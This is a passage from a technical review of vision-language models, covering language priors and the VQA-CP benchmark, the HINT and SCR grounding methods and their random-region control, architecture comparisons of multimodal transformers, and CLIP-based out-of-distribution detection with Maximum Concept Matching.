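| GPT-4V | 62.4 | 61.5 | 57.9 | 75.3 |

GPT-4V beats LLaVA-NeXT-34B by 9 points with the plain prompt but loses by almost 15 with the instruction. The plain prompt tests whether a model notices a problem without a warning, while the instruction tests whether it follows a rule about problems, so neither result is the correct one.

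On questions whose correct option was missing, adding a "None of the above" choice raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 0.6 to 38.8 but lowered LLaVA-NeXT-34B's from 53.2 to 29.9. Miyai and colleagues suspect that LLaVA-NeXT's training included no questions to which "None of the above" was the answer. But their prompt also told the models to reply with just a letter, an instruction they had already noticed makes models decline less often, and the experiment doesn't separate the two possible causes.

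Training a model to decline has an effect of similar size. Miyai and colleagues trained LLaVA-NeXT-13B further on 10,000 examples, of which 20% lacked the correct option and 20% had an unrelated image. The model's score on unrelated images rose from 29.8 to 59.6 with no change to its architecture, more than the 34-billion-parameter version scored with the plain prompt. The content of the examples also mattered. The 34-billion version declined 95.8% of questions with unrelated images after training on such questions, but only 32.0% after training on unrelated answer options.

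Developers rarely disclose how much training of this kind a commercial model has received. Miyai and colleagues think that GPT-4V's safety training may explain its results, and that LLaVA-NeXT may have learned some of the same behaviour from GPT-4V's responses. If so, both models' lead over LLaVA-1.5 is weak evidence of how any of the three relates text to image.

Miyai and colleagues published their work at the ACL conference in 2025, but the models in the table date from early 2024 or before, and newer ones may decline to answer far more readily. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) moves beyond multiple-choice questions to instructions that mention missing objects, contradict the facts, rely on ambiguous cues or ask for something impossible. These instructions contain no warning of a problem, so the closest match among Miyai and colleagues' three prompts is the plain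 one, on which LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM scored zero.

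## Training attention to look at the right region

A model can also fail on an ordinary photograph and a relevant question because it answers from the question alone. In 2019, two methods seemed to reduce this problem by training models to rely on the image regions that people consider relevant. A year later, in a control experiment, training on random regions worked just as well.

### Answers guessed from the question

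If someone asks "What color are the bananas?", a VQA model is likely to answer "yellow" even when the bananas in the picture are green. Researchers call such a tendency a language prior. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee et al., 2019) uses the banana example to explain why models neglect the image. The words "color", "bananas" and "yellow" are identical in every training example, while bananas look different in every picture, so the connection between the words is easier to learn. As another example, *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019) reports that about 40% of questions that begin with "what sport" have the answer "tennis".

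A model that relies on language priors can still do well on an ordinary test set, because the answers that are common in training are also common there. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, removed this advantage by building VQA-CP, short for "changing priors". They grouped the questions in VQA v2 by their first few words and their answer, then put each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. "What color is the dog?" might then be answered "white" in training and "black" in the test. About 99% of the content words in the test questions also appear in training, and both sets use the same kind of photographs. VQA-CP therefore measures robustness to a change in answer frequencies and contains no abnormal images or questions.

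Every model that Agrawal and colleagues tested did much worse on VQA-CP:

| Accuracy (%) | VQA v2 | VQA-CP |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 43.0 | 16.0 |
| Image and question, without attention | 51.6 | 19.7 |
| SAN, with attention to image regions | 52.0 | 25.0 |
| MCB, winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge | 59.7 | 36.3 |

SAN and the model without attention were almost equally accurate on VQA v2, but SAN lost 27 points on VQA-CP and the other model lost 32. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that attention may explain the smaller loss, though they did not isolate its effect.

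### Rewarding reliance on relevant regions

Selvaraju and colleagues' method, HINT, uses maps of where people needed to look. Volunteers made these maps by sharpening parts of a blurred image until they could answer a question about it. HINT gives each region a human importance score based on how much of the sharpening fell inside it.

The method then measures how strongly the model's answer depends on each region. If $o$ is the score of the correct answer and $v_{r,i}$ is the $i$-th feature of region $r$, the region's importance to the model is

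$$\alpha_r = \sum_i \frac{\partial o}{\partial v_{r,i}}$$

HINT compares the regions in pairs. When the model's order differs from the human order, it adds the difference between the two values of $\alpha$ to the training loss. Suppose the human scores are 0.9 for the bananas and 0.3 for the market stall behind them, while the model's values are 0.2 and 0.5. The model ranks the stall above the bananas, so this pair adds $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$ to the loss.

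Wu and Mooney noticed that a model can rely on the right region and still give the wrong answer. In VQA-CP's training set, bedrooms are the most common type of room, so a model may call a bathroom a bedroom even if the sink strongly affects its scores. Their method, SCR, finds the relevant region that most influences the correct answer. It then penalises any wrong answer that both scores higher than the correct one and depends more on this region.

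Both methods started from BUTD and reported large gains on VQA-CP:

| Accuracy (%) | VQA-CP before | VQA-CP after | VQA v2 before | VQA v2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HINT | 39.5 | 46.7 | 62.9 | 63.4 |
| HINT's loss applied to attention weights | 39.5 | 39.4 | 62.9 | 63.2 |
| SCR, with people's written explanations | 39.7 | 49.5 | 63.5 | 62.2 |

The second row is the only one in which the training acted directly on attention weights, and it produced no gain on VQA-CP. Selvaraju and colleagues attribute this to the layers after attention, which can still ignore the image. They also masked regions one at a time and recorded how much the answer's score changed. This change had a rank correlation of 0.10 with attention and 0.48 with the gradients. A large attention weight in BUTD is therefore weak evidence that the region affected the answer, which is also a reason to be cautious about MAP.

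Two details already suggested that the regions might not be responsible for the gains. Wu and Mooney reached 48.5% without human explanations, by choosing regions that matched nouns in the question and answer. The improvement was also concentrated in yes/no questions, where HINT raised accuracy from 45.2% to 67.3%. It lowered accuracy on number questions from 12.0% to 10.6%, even though counting depends on finding the right objects and better use of regions should have helped.

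### The control with random regions

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with the wrong regions. In one version they reversed the human scores, replacing each score $s$ with $1-s$, so that the model learned to rely on irrelevant regions. In another they drew the scores at random and kept them fixed. In a third they drew new random scores on every pass through the data. Each result is the average of five runs:

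| Accuracy (%) | VQA-CP training set | VQA-CP test set | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 84.0 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| HINT, relevant regions | 73.9 | 48.2 | 61.3 |
| HINT, irrelevant regions | 71.2 | 48.0 | 60.3 |
| HINT, fixed random regions | 72.0 | 48.1 | 59.5 |
| HINT, changing random regions | 71.9 | 48.1 | 59.4 |
| SCR, relevant regions | 75.9 | 49.1 | 61.3 |
| SCR, irrelevant regions | 75.7 | 49.2 | 59.1 |
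| SCR, fixed random regions | 70.0 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
| SCR, changing random regions | 69.6 | 49.2 | 61.5 |
| Regulariser without regions, 1% of the data | 78.0 | 48.9 | 62.6 |
| Regulariser without regions, all the data | 75.7 | 48.2 | 62.4 |

On the VQA-CP test set, the choice of regions changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, and the differences were not statistically significant. Both methods also lowered accuracy on ordinary VQA v2 questions. HINT's published gain on VQA v2 came from further training on the whole training set. When Shrestha and colleagues trained only on the examples with human maps, as they did for VQA-CP, HINT lowered accuracy instead.

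They conclude that the extra training weakens the language priors by making the model fit its training data less well. "No" is more common than "yes" in VQA-CP's training set but less common in its test set. Suppose a model can't tell the answer to 100 test questions, and the answer to 70 of them is "yes". If it always guesses "no", as it learned to do in training, it gets 30 right. If the extra training makes it guess "yes" and "no" equally often, it gets about 50 right without using the image any better.

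To test this explanation, Shrestha and colleagues designed a regulariser that contains no information about regions. It adds a second loss that pulls the score of every answer towards zero, including that of the correct one:

$$L = \text{BCE}(p, t) + \lambda\,\text{BCE}(p, 0)$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, $p$ contains the model's answer probabilities, and $t$ contains the targets. For a single answer, the loss is lowest at $p = t/(1+\lambda)$, so with $\lambda = 1$ a target of 1 becomes 0.5. This regulariser matched the gains of HINT and SCR. Scaling down the probabilities doesn't explain these gains by itself, because dividing them all by the same number leaves the top answer unchanged. The improvement must depend on how the extra training changes an imperfectly fitted model, and "forgetting the priors" is still a hypothesis about how that happens.

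Shrestha and colleagues also measured grounding directly, meaning whether correct answers depended on relevant regions. When HINT was trained with relevant regions, the region that most influenced its answer was among the three that people rated highest for 29.8% of its correct answers. The figure for SCR was 19.8%. Each method's other versions scored lower. With 36 regions per image, a random choice would succeed about 8% of the time, so HINT did learn something about relevant regions, but this didn't make it more accurate on VQA-CP than the versions trained with random regions.

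On questions whose answers are neither yes/no nor a number, SCR scored 48.0% with relevant regions and 45.1% with random ones. This difference doesn't show in the overall accuracies because the random version did better on yes/no questions, with 74.7% against 70.3%. But BUTD had already reached 47.2% on the first group, and the regulariser without regions reached 47.8%. Relevant regions may therefore have prevented some damage from the extra training, but they added almost nothing beyond the simple regulariser.

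### Exploiting the construction of VQA-CP

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020), co-written by the three researchers behind the control, critiques VQA-CP more broadly. For many question types in VQA-CP, answers that are common in training are rare in the test set and vice versa. A method can exploit this without looking at the picture or reading past the first few words of the question.

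To demonstrate this, Teney, Kafle and colleagues drew answers at random, weighting each by the inverse of its training frequency. If 80% of the training answers to a type of question are "no" and 20% are "yes", this method answers "yes" 80% of the time. It scored 83.3% on yes/no questions and 49.3% on number questions, above all the published methods in their comparison, while BUTD scored 43.0% and 12.2%. The random method got almost nothing right on other questions, because those questions have too many possible answers.

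Researchers can also exploit the inversion unintentionally. VQA-CP has no official validation set, and almost all published methods used the test set to choose settings or decide when to stop training. This favours settings that happen to invert the answer frequencies. Many researchers then checked ordinary performance by retraining on VQA v2, where answers are more balanced and the side effects are smaller.

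In a further experiment, Teney, Kafle and colleagues paired questions with random images and trained BUTD to give the usual answer a low score. With the setting that did best on the VQA-CP test set, accuracy there rose from 38.8% to 55.4%, but accuracy on held-out questions with the same answer frequencies as the training set fell from 64.7% to 54.2%. Retraining on VQA v2 hid most of this loss, making it look like only 2.7 points. A weaker setting lost less on the held-out questions and reached 46.0% on the test questions that are neither yes/no nor numerical, compared with 44.0% for BUTD. The researchers think this may be a real improvement in generalisation and recommend judging methods on questions that are neither yes/no nor numerical.

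They also noticed that the training questions with human attention maps have answer frequencies closer to those of the test set. HINT, SCR and the versions with random regions all used these questions, so they may have benefited from this. This bias can't be the whole explanation, because Selvaraju and colleagues gained nothing when they used the same maps to train attention weights, and the regulariser without regions did not need the maps.

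### Scoring rare and frequent answers separately

*Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) proposed an alternative called GQA-OOD. Models train on the usual GQA training set, and the benchmark measures their accuracy on rare and frequent answers separately. It also has a validation set with the same kind of shift, so researchers don't need to tune on the test set.

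The benchmark groups questions by type and subject, such as the colour of roses, and keeps only the groups whose answers are unevenly distributed. An answer counts as rare if it occurs at most 1.2 times as often as the average answer in its group. Suppose 100 questions about the colour of roses have the answers red (70), white (20), pink (6) and blue (4). The average is 25 and the limit is 30, so every answer except red is rare. Because groups depend on the subject, a colour can be rare for roses but not for violets. VQA-CP groups questions only by their opening words.

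| Accuracy (%) | Rare answers | Frequent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 24.0 | 34.8 |
| BUTD | 42.1 | 49.1 |
| MCAN | 46.5 | 53.4 |
| BAN | 47.2 | 51.9 |
| LXMERT | 49.8 | 57.7 |

BAN beat BUTD by 5.1 points on rare answers and 2.8 on frequent ones, as would be expected if attention between words and regions reduced reliance on priors. But BAN and BUTD differ in more than their attention, and MCAN, which also relates words to regions, had nearly the same gap between rare and frequent answers as BUTD. Only 1,063 questions have rare answers, so a difference of a point or two is weak evidence. LXMERT also had the advantage of pretraining on about nine million image–text pairs.

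Kervadec and colleagues also tested a transformer that received GQA's annotated objects instead of features from an object detector. Its accuracy hardly depended on how rare the answer was. Some apparent reliance on priors may therefore come from poor recognition, since a model that can't detect the colour of a rose can do little except guess the usual one.

Three methods for reducing language bias had done well on VQA-CP, but all of them lowered BUTD's accuracy on GQA-OOD's rare answers. One of them, LM, scored 52.0% on VQA-CP, but its 32.2% on the rare answers was about ten points below unmodified BUTD. Kervadec and colleagues did not test HINT or SCR.

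### What the random-region control leaves open

The control shows that HINT's and SCR's gains on VQA-CP are not evidence that relying on the right regions makes a model robust. It covers only these two methods, which were both applied to BUTD and acted on gradients rather than attention weights. It doesn't show that region information is useless, or that a model with cross-modal attention is no more robust than one without it.

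Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, developed a method that passed the same control. They aligned the model's gradients with human importance scores and also trained the model to answer correctly from the important regions alone, to rely little on unimportant regions, and to be uncertain when the important regions were missing. The last objective resembles the 2021 study's training on anomalies, but it acts on the answer probabilities. Ying and colleagues report gains on both ordinary and shifted test sets, and no such gains with random regions.

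HINT and SCR may also have failed because the relevant regions often contained the wrong information. Reich and Schultz (2024) found in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* that the object detector's output included everything needed to answer only 30% of their GQA training questions. If the detector labels a cow as a horse, rewarding the model for using that region teaches it to answer "cow" from the features of a horse.

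They described each object in words, as a name with attributes, so that they could check its content. For training, they corrected the wrong descriptions and added the missing objects. They then marked the relevant regions in two ways, by location alone or by location and content. More than half of the regions marked by location alone were in fact irrelevant. The table shows accuracy on shifted test questions for which the detector had found all the necessary information:

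| Accuracy (%) | Original training inputs | Corrected inputs, marked by location | Corrected inputs, marked by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD, no region training | 55.9 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Attention weights aligned | 55.3 | 64.0 | 66.2 |
| HINT | 54.8 | 63.4 | 64.2 |
| SCR | 56.1 | 63.9 | 64.3 |
| VisFIS | 57.6 | 66.4 | 68.8 |

With the original inputs, HINT and SCR did little or nothing, consistent with the control. With corrected inputs, training attention weights directly improved accuracy by 3.7 points, although Selvaraju and colleagues had found this method ineffective. More accurate marking accounted for 2.2 of those points, which is evidence that the choice of region mattered. For HINT and SCR, it accounted for less than a point.

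Attention alignment also raised accuracy by 1.3 points on unshifted questions with complete information, which suggests that it did more than weaken the priors. Over all shifted questions, however, it raised accuracy by only 1.4 points, and over all unshifted questions it lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. The corrections also required annotations of every relevant object, which are rarely available. Reich and Schultz show that training attention can help when the visual information is good, but not that it would help much in an ordinary system.

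### Neglect of the image in later models

Replacing BUTD with large pretrained models has not removed the problem. In *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?*, Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) survey research on modality collapse, in which a model relies on one of its inputs and fails to use the other. They conclude that it happens often in vision-language models and that text usually dominates. In one counting experiment they describe, models answered "two" 51% of the time. In a navigation task, hiding the text sharply reduced performance, but hiding all the visual input did not.

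The survey also covers generative models like LLaVA. Two studies from 2024 found that the language model in such systems attends to irrelevant tokens and so makes poor use of the image. But the research Sim and colleagues cite on the causes of collapse dates from 2016 to 2024, so it can't show how often the strongest models of 2026 neglect an image.

Swapping the images between questions while keeping the model fixed is a good way to test whether the model neglects them. If accuracy falls from 70% to 45%, the 25-point drop is due to losing the right images. If it falls only to 68%, the model was answering almost entirely from the text, whatever its attention weights. Comparing a model that receives images with a text-only model is not a reliable test, because adding an image encoder also adds trainable parameters, which can improve the results even if the visual features are irrelevant.

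Sim and colleagues also attribute some of the neglect to pretraining that matches whole images with whole captions. X-VLM, the transformer in the 2024 benchmark, additionally learned to match phrases with image regions and to predict where the described objects were. It outperformed BLIP after training on about 4 million images, while BLIP had trained on 129 million image–text pairs without region-level training. This suggests that information about regions may be more useful during pretraining than in a short correction afterwards, although the two models also differ in architecture.

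## Comparing architectures under the same training conditions

X-VLM and BLIP differ in architecture, training data and training objectives, as do most pairs of published vision-language models. *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* tried to isolate the effect of architecture. It expressed single-stream and dual-stream transformers as versions of one formula, then trained five models on the same data.

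### Attention scores in four blocks

A single-stream transformer computes a raw attention score for every pair of items in its input, whether they are words or image regions. Let $Q_L$ and $K_L$ contain the queries and keys of the words, and $Q_V$ and $K_V$ those of the regions. The full table of scores is then

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} Q_L \\ Q_V \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} K_L^{\top} & K_V^{\top} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} Q_L K_L^{\top} & Q_L K_V^{\top} \\ Q_V K_L^{\top} & Q_V K_V^{\top} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} S_{LL} & S_{LV} \\ S_{VL} & S_{VV} \end{pmatrix}$$

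The top row contains the text-to-text and text-to-image scores, and the bottom row contains the image-to-text and image-to-image scores. Fourteen words and 36 regions give 2,500 scores, of which 196 are text-to-text, 504 are in each of the two cross-modal blocks, and 1,296 are image-to-image.

In a dual-stream model, the within-modality layers use only the blocks $S_{LL}$ and $S_{VV}$, and the cross-modal layers use only $S_{LV}$ and $S_{VL}$. Setting the unwanted blocks to $-\infty$ before the softmax gives them zero weight and turns a single-stream layer into either kind. The equivalence is exact only if words and regions share the same learned attention parameters, as they do in LXMERT's cross-modal layers.

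The blocks also determine which items compete for weight. Suppose the word "hydrant" has raw scores of 2 and 1 for two words and 3 and 0 for two regions. In a single-stream layer, all four share a total weight of one, and the best region gets

$$\frac{e^3}{e^2 + e^1 + e^3 + e^0} = \frac{20.1}{31.2} \approx 0.64$$

A cross-modal layer in a dual-stream model splits attention only between the two regions, so the same region gets 0.95. A MAP threshold that suits one family may therefore be wrong for the other, even if both models compute identical raw scores.

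### Five models with the same training

The published versions of these models were trained on different data. LXMERT seemed the best at VQA, but its pretraining had included a question-answering task and data similar to the test questions. The models were also trained on different shares of VQA v2's validation set.

The researchers retrained two dual-stream models, ViLBERT and LXMERT, and three single-stream models, VL-BERT, VisualBERT and UNITER. All five started from the language model BERT and received 36 regions per image from the same frozen object detector. They were pretrained on Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 2.77 million captioned web images, where they learned to predict hidden words, predict the contents of hidden regions, and judge whether a caption belonged to an image. The researchers also fixed the hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through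 the data.

They then fine-tuned each model, meaning that they trained it further on a particular task. Besides VQA v2, the tasks were RefCOCO+ (finding the region that a phrase describes), NLVR2 (judging whether a sentence is true of two photographs) and Flickr30K (finding the image for a caption, or the caption for an image):

| Score (%) | ViLBERT | LXMERT | VL-BERT | VisualBERT | UNITER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
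| VQA v2 | 68.7 | 67.1 | 68.3 | 68.2 | 68.8 |
| RefCOCO+ | 71.4 | 68.8 | 71.1 | 69.7 | 71.9 |
| NLVR2 | 72.4 | 69.1 | 72.6 | 71.3 | 72.9 |
| Flickr30K, find image | 59.8 | 50.4 | 57.9 | 61.1 | 60.9 |
| Flickr30K, find caption | 76.7 | 62.5 | 68.5 | 75.5 | 74.2 |

Apart from LXMERT, the models are within 0.6 points of one another on VQA v2. The table shows each model's first pretraining run, which makes LXMERT look worse than it usually was. When the researchers pretrained every model ten times, LXMERT's first run was its worst, and its score for finding captions in that run was 10 points below its average.

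Each of the ten runs used a different random seed, which determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of any weights not taken from BERT. Changing the seed could move a model's score by more than a point on several tasks. The researchers also fine-tuned a single pretrained copy of each model ten times on RefCOCO+ and NLVR2. The standard deviation averaged 0.3 points, and the best and worst runs often differed by at least one point. The gaps between four of the five architectures on VQA v2 are therefore no larger than those that changing the seed can produce.

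The researchers compared the two families with an analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ by more than the variation within groups would predict. They found a significant difference only for finding captions, but their threshold was strict, at 0.005 with a further correction for multiple tests. At the more common threshold of 0.05, corrected for five tests, the families would differ significantly on every task except RefCOCO+. The dual-stream group contained only ViLBERT, because the researchers left LXMERT out after its poor results. The test therefore provides little evidence about dual-stream models in general, though it suggests that any difference between the families is small.

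Individual models differed significantly on every task. In this setup, the three single-stream models differ only in the embedding layer, which turns words and region features into the vectors the transformer receives. VisualBERT's embedding omits the location of each region, which probably explains its low score on RefCOCO+. The researchers also swapped the embedding layers of ViLBERT and UNITER. Neither layer was better on all tasks, but the researchers trained each combination only once.

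The study concludes that training data and hyperparameters explain most of the differences between the published results. All the models compared have cross-modal attention, so the study doesn't show how well a model would do without it.

### Whether a one-point gap means anything

Many papers compare one run of a new model with one run of an old one, partly because repeated runs are expensive. The researchers estimate that pretraining one model ten times and testing it on four tasks would take a four-GPU machine two months and cost about $6,000.

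Chen, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning More May Not Be Better*, trained a model based on ViLBERT ten times on each of 12 tasks. On VQA v2, its accuracy averaged 70.3% with a standard deviation of 0.56, and the runs ranged from 69.18% to 70.71%. If the results are roughly normally distributed, the difference between two runs of this same model has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{0.56^2 + 0.56^2} \approx 0.79$$

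A gap of at least one point is then 1.26 standard deviations or more, which happens by chance about 21% of the time. The same calculation for other tasks gives very different answers:

| Task | Standard deviation of one run | Chance of a gap of at least one point |
|---|---|---|
| Flickr30K, find image | 0.87 | 42% |
| VQA v2 | 0.56 | 21% |
| NLVR2 | 0.50 | 16% |
| SNLI-VE (does the image support a sentence?) | 0.16 | below 0.01% |

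A one-point gap between single runs would be weak evidence on VQA v2 but strong evidence on SNLI-VE. Averaging over several runs makes the VQA v2 comparison more reliable. The difference between the two models' averages has a standard deviation of 0.46 points with three runs per model and 0.25 with ten, so a one-point gap between ten-run averages would be four standard deviations. Chen and colleagues later trained the same model three times and got an average of 69.6%, 0.7 points below the ten-run average.

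These percentages don't transfer directly to other experiments. With the standard deviation of 0.3 from *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked*, a one-point gap would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. Chen and colleagues used a quarter of the original batch size to fit the training on their server, which may have made their results less stable. Researchers therefore need to measure the variation in their own setup. Most of the detection results discussed so far lack such a measurement, including the 2024 benchmark's difference of 0.010 between X-VLM with and without joint pretraining.

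### Removing cross-modal attention

*Decoupling the Role of Data, Attention, and Losses in Multimodal Transformers* (Hendricks, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) compares types of attention within a single framework. Its standard model is similar to ViLBERT and was also trained on Conceptual Captions. This model uses coattention, in which words attend to image regions and regions attend to words. The alternatives are merged attention, in which every word and region attends to all words and regions; versions in which only one modality attends to the other; and a version in which each modality attends only to itself.

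Their main test was to find which of 1,000 Flickr30K images a caption describes. "Zero-shot" in the table means that the model had no fine-tuning on the dataset:

| Correct image ranked first (%) | Flickr30K, zero-shot | Flickr30K, fine-tuned | COCO, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coattention | 41.9 | 59.1 | 21.3 |
| Merged attention | 40.0 | 57.0 | 19.6 |
| Only words attend to regions | 33.6 | 52.5 | 17.0 |
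| Only regions attend to words | 31.6 | 46.3 | 16.0 |
| No cross-modal attention | 16.9 | 15.4 | 8.0 |
| Simpler baseline, no cross-modal attention | 25.4 | 40.9 | 13.0 |

The first and fifth models have the same number of parameters and the same training objectives, so the 25-point gap between them on Flickr30K is much better evidence for cross-modal attention than a comparison of published models. A model with only one coattention layer reached 37.2%, so depth doesn't explain the gap either.

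However, the gap probably overstates the effect of cross-modal attention. Without it, the model did slightly worse after fine-tuning than before, which suggests that the training procedure did not suit it. The simpler baseline, which averages the region features and passes them through a small network, did considerably better. It was trained with a contrastive loss, which compares each matching pair with many mismatched ones. When Hendricks and colleagues gave a version of the model without cross-modal attention a contrastive loss with 1,024 mismatched examples, its score rose from 15.0% to 19.7%. A model with one coattention layer gained nothing from a contrastive loss, although memory limits allowed only 32 mismatched examples. Coattention's advantage over the baseline is 16.5 points, but the two models differ in more than attention.

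Other choices had effects of similar size. Training the coattention model without the task of predicting hidden words lowered its score from 41.9% to 20.2%. Drawing equally from four pretraining datasets, instead of in proportion to their size, raised the score on COCO from 26.4% to 37.1%, probably because the model trained more often on COCO. ViLBERT, the most similar published model, scored 31.9% on Flickr30K, ten points below Hendricks and colleagues' version trained on the same dataset.

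Hendricks and colleagues found, as did *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked*, that single-stream and dual-stream attention perform about equally well. Coattention's lead of 1.9 points over merged attention is hard to interpret because they report no repeated pretraining runs. The two studies differ on how much architecture matters, mainly because they compared different sets of models. Performance varied little among models with full cross-modal attention but changed a lot when that attention was removed. Hendricks and colleagues did not repeat the attention comparison on VQA, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

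### Crediting cross-attention from public models

In *Probing Conceptual Understanding of Large Visual-Language Models*, Schiappa, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) also conclude that cross-attention helps, but they compared ten publicly available models. In one of their tests, Probe-R, a model receives a photograph and must choose between a correct description and one with an implausible relation, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. For a picture of a skateboarder, the options might be "a man on skateboard" and "a man growing inside of skateboard".

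The supplement to *Probing Conceptual Understanding of Large Visual-Language Models* (2024) lists the models' sizes and training data, which show how much else varied:

| Model | Cross-modal attention | Parameters (millions) | Pretraining images (millions) | Probe-R accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | no | 150 | 400 | 53.5 |
| FLAVA | yes | 358 | 70 | 68.3 |
| ViLT | yes | 112 | 4.2 | 69.0 |
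| BridgeTower | yes | 865 | 4.2 | 82.2 |

BridgeTower did best, but it is the largest of the four and contains an image encoder taken from CLIP, so it also benefits from CLIP's training. ViLT outperformed CLIP even though it is smaller and trained on about a hundredth as many images. The kind of data might explain ViLT's lead. ViLT and BridgeTower trained on Visual Genome and COCO, which supplied the images and descriptions for Schiappa and colleagues' tests. Visual Genome includes many short descriptions of individual regions, and these often state how two objects are related.

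Schiappa and colleagues' follow-up supports this explanation. They fine-tuned CLIP on material from the same two datasets, using descriptions with swapped relations or attributes as negative examples, and averaged the new weights with the original ones. Fine-tuning only the text encoder raised CLIP's accuracy on Probe-R from 53.5% to 71.1%, above ViLT's, without adding cross-modal attention. The training images did not appear in Probe-R, but the negative examples closely resembled the test, so CLIP may have learned the test's format more than it learned about relations. The fine-tuning also lowered its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, from 63.6% to 57.9%.

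Cross-attention might still have contributed to the original results. To find out, Schiappa and colleagues would have had to train models with and without it on the same data, as Hendricks and colleagues did.

### Fusion in generative models

Similar comparisons now exist between generative models that insert visual tokens, like LLaVA, and those that add cross-attention layers, like Flamingo. The two designs use the four blocks differently. Each token in a language model attends only to earlier tokens, so if the image comes before the question, visual tokens never attend to the question and $S_{VL}$ is unused. Cross-attention also omits $S_{VV}$ inside the language model and computes $S_{LL}$ and $S_{LV}$ in separate softmaxes.

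Published cross-attention models have usually done worse, especially at reading documents and charts. In *CASA*, Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025) trained both designs in the same setup and found that the gap shrank to a few percent on most benchmarks. Their plain cross-attention model also outperformed larger published cross-attention models with more elaborate designs. As with the older transformers, much of the apparent difference between architectures came from training. The paper also found that cross-attention needed about half as much memory during training.

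*Efficient Architectures for High Resolution Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite result, with cross-attention outperforming a LLaVA-style design. The researchers kept the language model frozen. They trained new layers throughout it in the cross-attention version, but only a linear projection and, in some runs, the image encoder in the LLaVA-style version. Which design performs better may therefore depend on which parts of the model researchers train.

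Results from small models might not hold for large ones. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) compares early fusion, in which one transformer processes the image and text together from the start, with late fusion, in which a separate encoder processes the image first. Early fusion did better when the models had the same total number of parameters or the same training computation. With the image encoder fixed at 300 million parameters, the gap narrowed as the text model grew.

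### From ordinary tasks to unexpected inputs

These studies show how to compare architectures, but they mostly measure performance on ordinary tasks and don't show which architecture is best at detecting anomalies. Even retrieval, which requires a model to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones, is easier than detection in one respect, because it compares different images for the same caption, while a detector needs a single threshold that works for every pair. Suppose a model gives one caption a score of 0.9 with the right image and 0.8 with a wrong one, and gives another caption 0.6 and 0.5. It retrieves the right image both times, but its AUROC as a detector is only 0.75 because the mismatched pair at 0.8 scores higher than the matching pair at 0.6.

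Hendricks and colleagues' zero-shot test involves a mild shift, from web captions to the captions in Flickr30K. Without fine-tuning on Flickr30K, scores were lower by 17.2 points for coattention, 17.0 for merged attention, and 15.5 for the simpler baseline. As a share of the fine-tuned score, the baseline lost more (38%, against 29% for coattention). But fine-tuning also gives a model extra training, so these losses are not due to the shift alone.

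*Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* includes one test on altered inputs, a version of NLVR2 with small changes that reverse the right answer. LXMERT scored about 15 points lower on it than on the ordinary test. Models that had done much better than LXMERT on the ordinary test scored about the same as LXMERT on the altered one. The researchers infer that all five models would perform similarly on out-of-distribution data. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one task, particularly since the altered examples are still ordinary photographs and sentences.

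Schiappa and colleagues covered part of an image's background with a patch and asked models to recognise the objects. ViLT's mean average precision, a measure of recognition accuracy, fell from 83.5 to 71.4, while BridgeTower's stayed at 81.9. They suggest that single-stream transformers like ViLT may be more vulnerable to such patches. But ViLT scored 83.3 when they replaced the entire background, so it does not seem generally sensitive to unfamiliar surroundings. Cross-modal attention alone cannot explain ViLT's drop, because BridgeTower has it too.

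## CLIP and other models without cross-modal attention

CLIP has no cross-modal attention, since it encodes images and text separately and only then computes their similarity. Researchers widely use CLIP to detect images of unknown classes, so at least this kind of detection does not require cross-modal attention. It is less clear whether the text helps CLIP detect such images or whether its success comes from training on 400 million image–text pairs.

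### Maximum Concept Matching

To classify photographs with CLIP, a user writes a list of class names. CLIP encodes a prompt such as "this is a photo of a cat" for each name and assigns the photograph to the class with the most similar prompt. Like a VQA classifier, it always chooses something from the list. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, turn the similarities into a score for whether the image belongs to any class on the list. They call it Maximum Concept Matching (MCM). If $s_i(x)$ is the cosine similarity between image $x$ and the prompt for class $i$, and there are $K$ classes, the score is

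$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

This is the formula for MSP with cosine similarities in place of a classifier's raw scores, plus a temperature $\tau$, which Ming and colleagues set to 1. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and bird:

| Photograph | Cat | Dog | Bird | Largest similarity | MCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a cat | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.357 |
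| a teapot | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.337 |

The largest similarity alone would rank the teapot as more normal than the cat. MCM ranks them correctly because the cat photograph fits one prompt much better than the others, while the teapot fits all three about equally. Both scores are close to 1/3, but a threshold of 0.345 still separates them. When the similarities differ this little, the score is approximately

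$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{s_{\max} - \bar{s}}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average similarity. MCM therefore orders images by how far the best match is above the average. The approximation also explains why raising $\tau$ from 1 to 10 made little difference in Ming and colleagues' tests.

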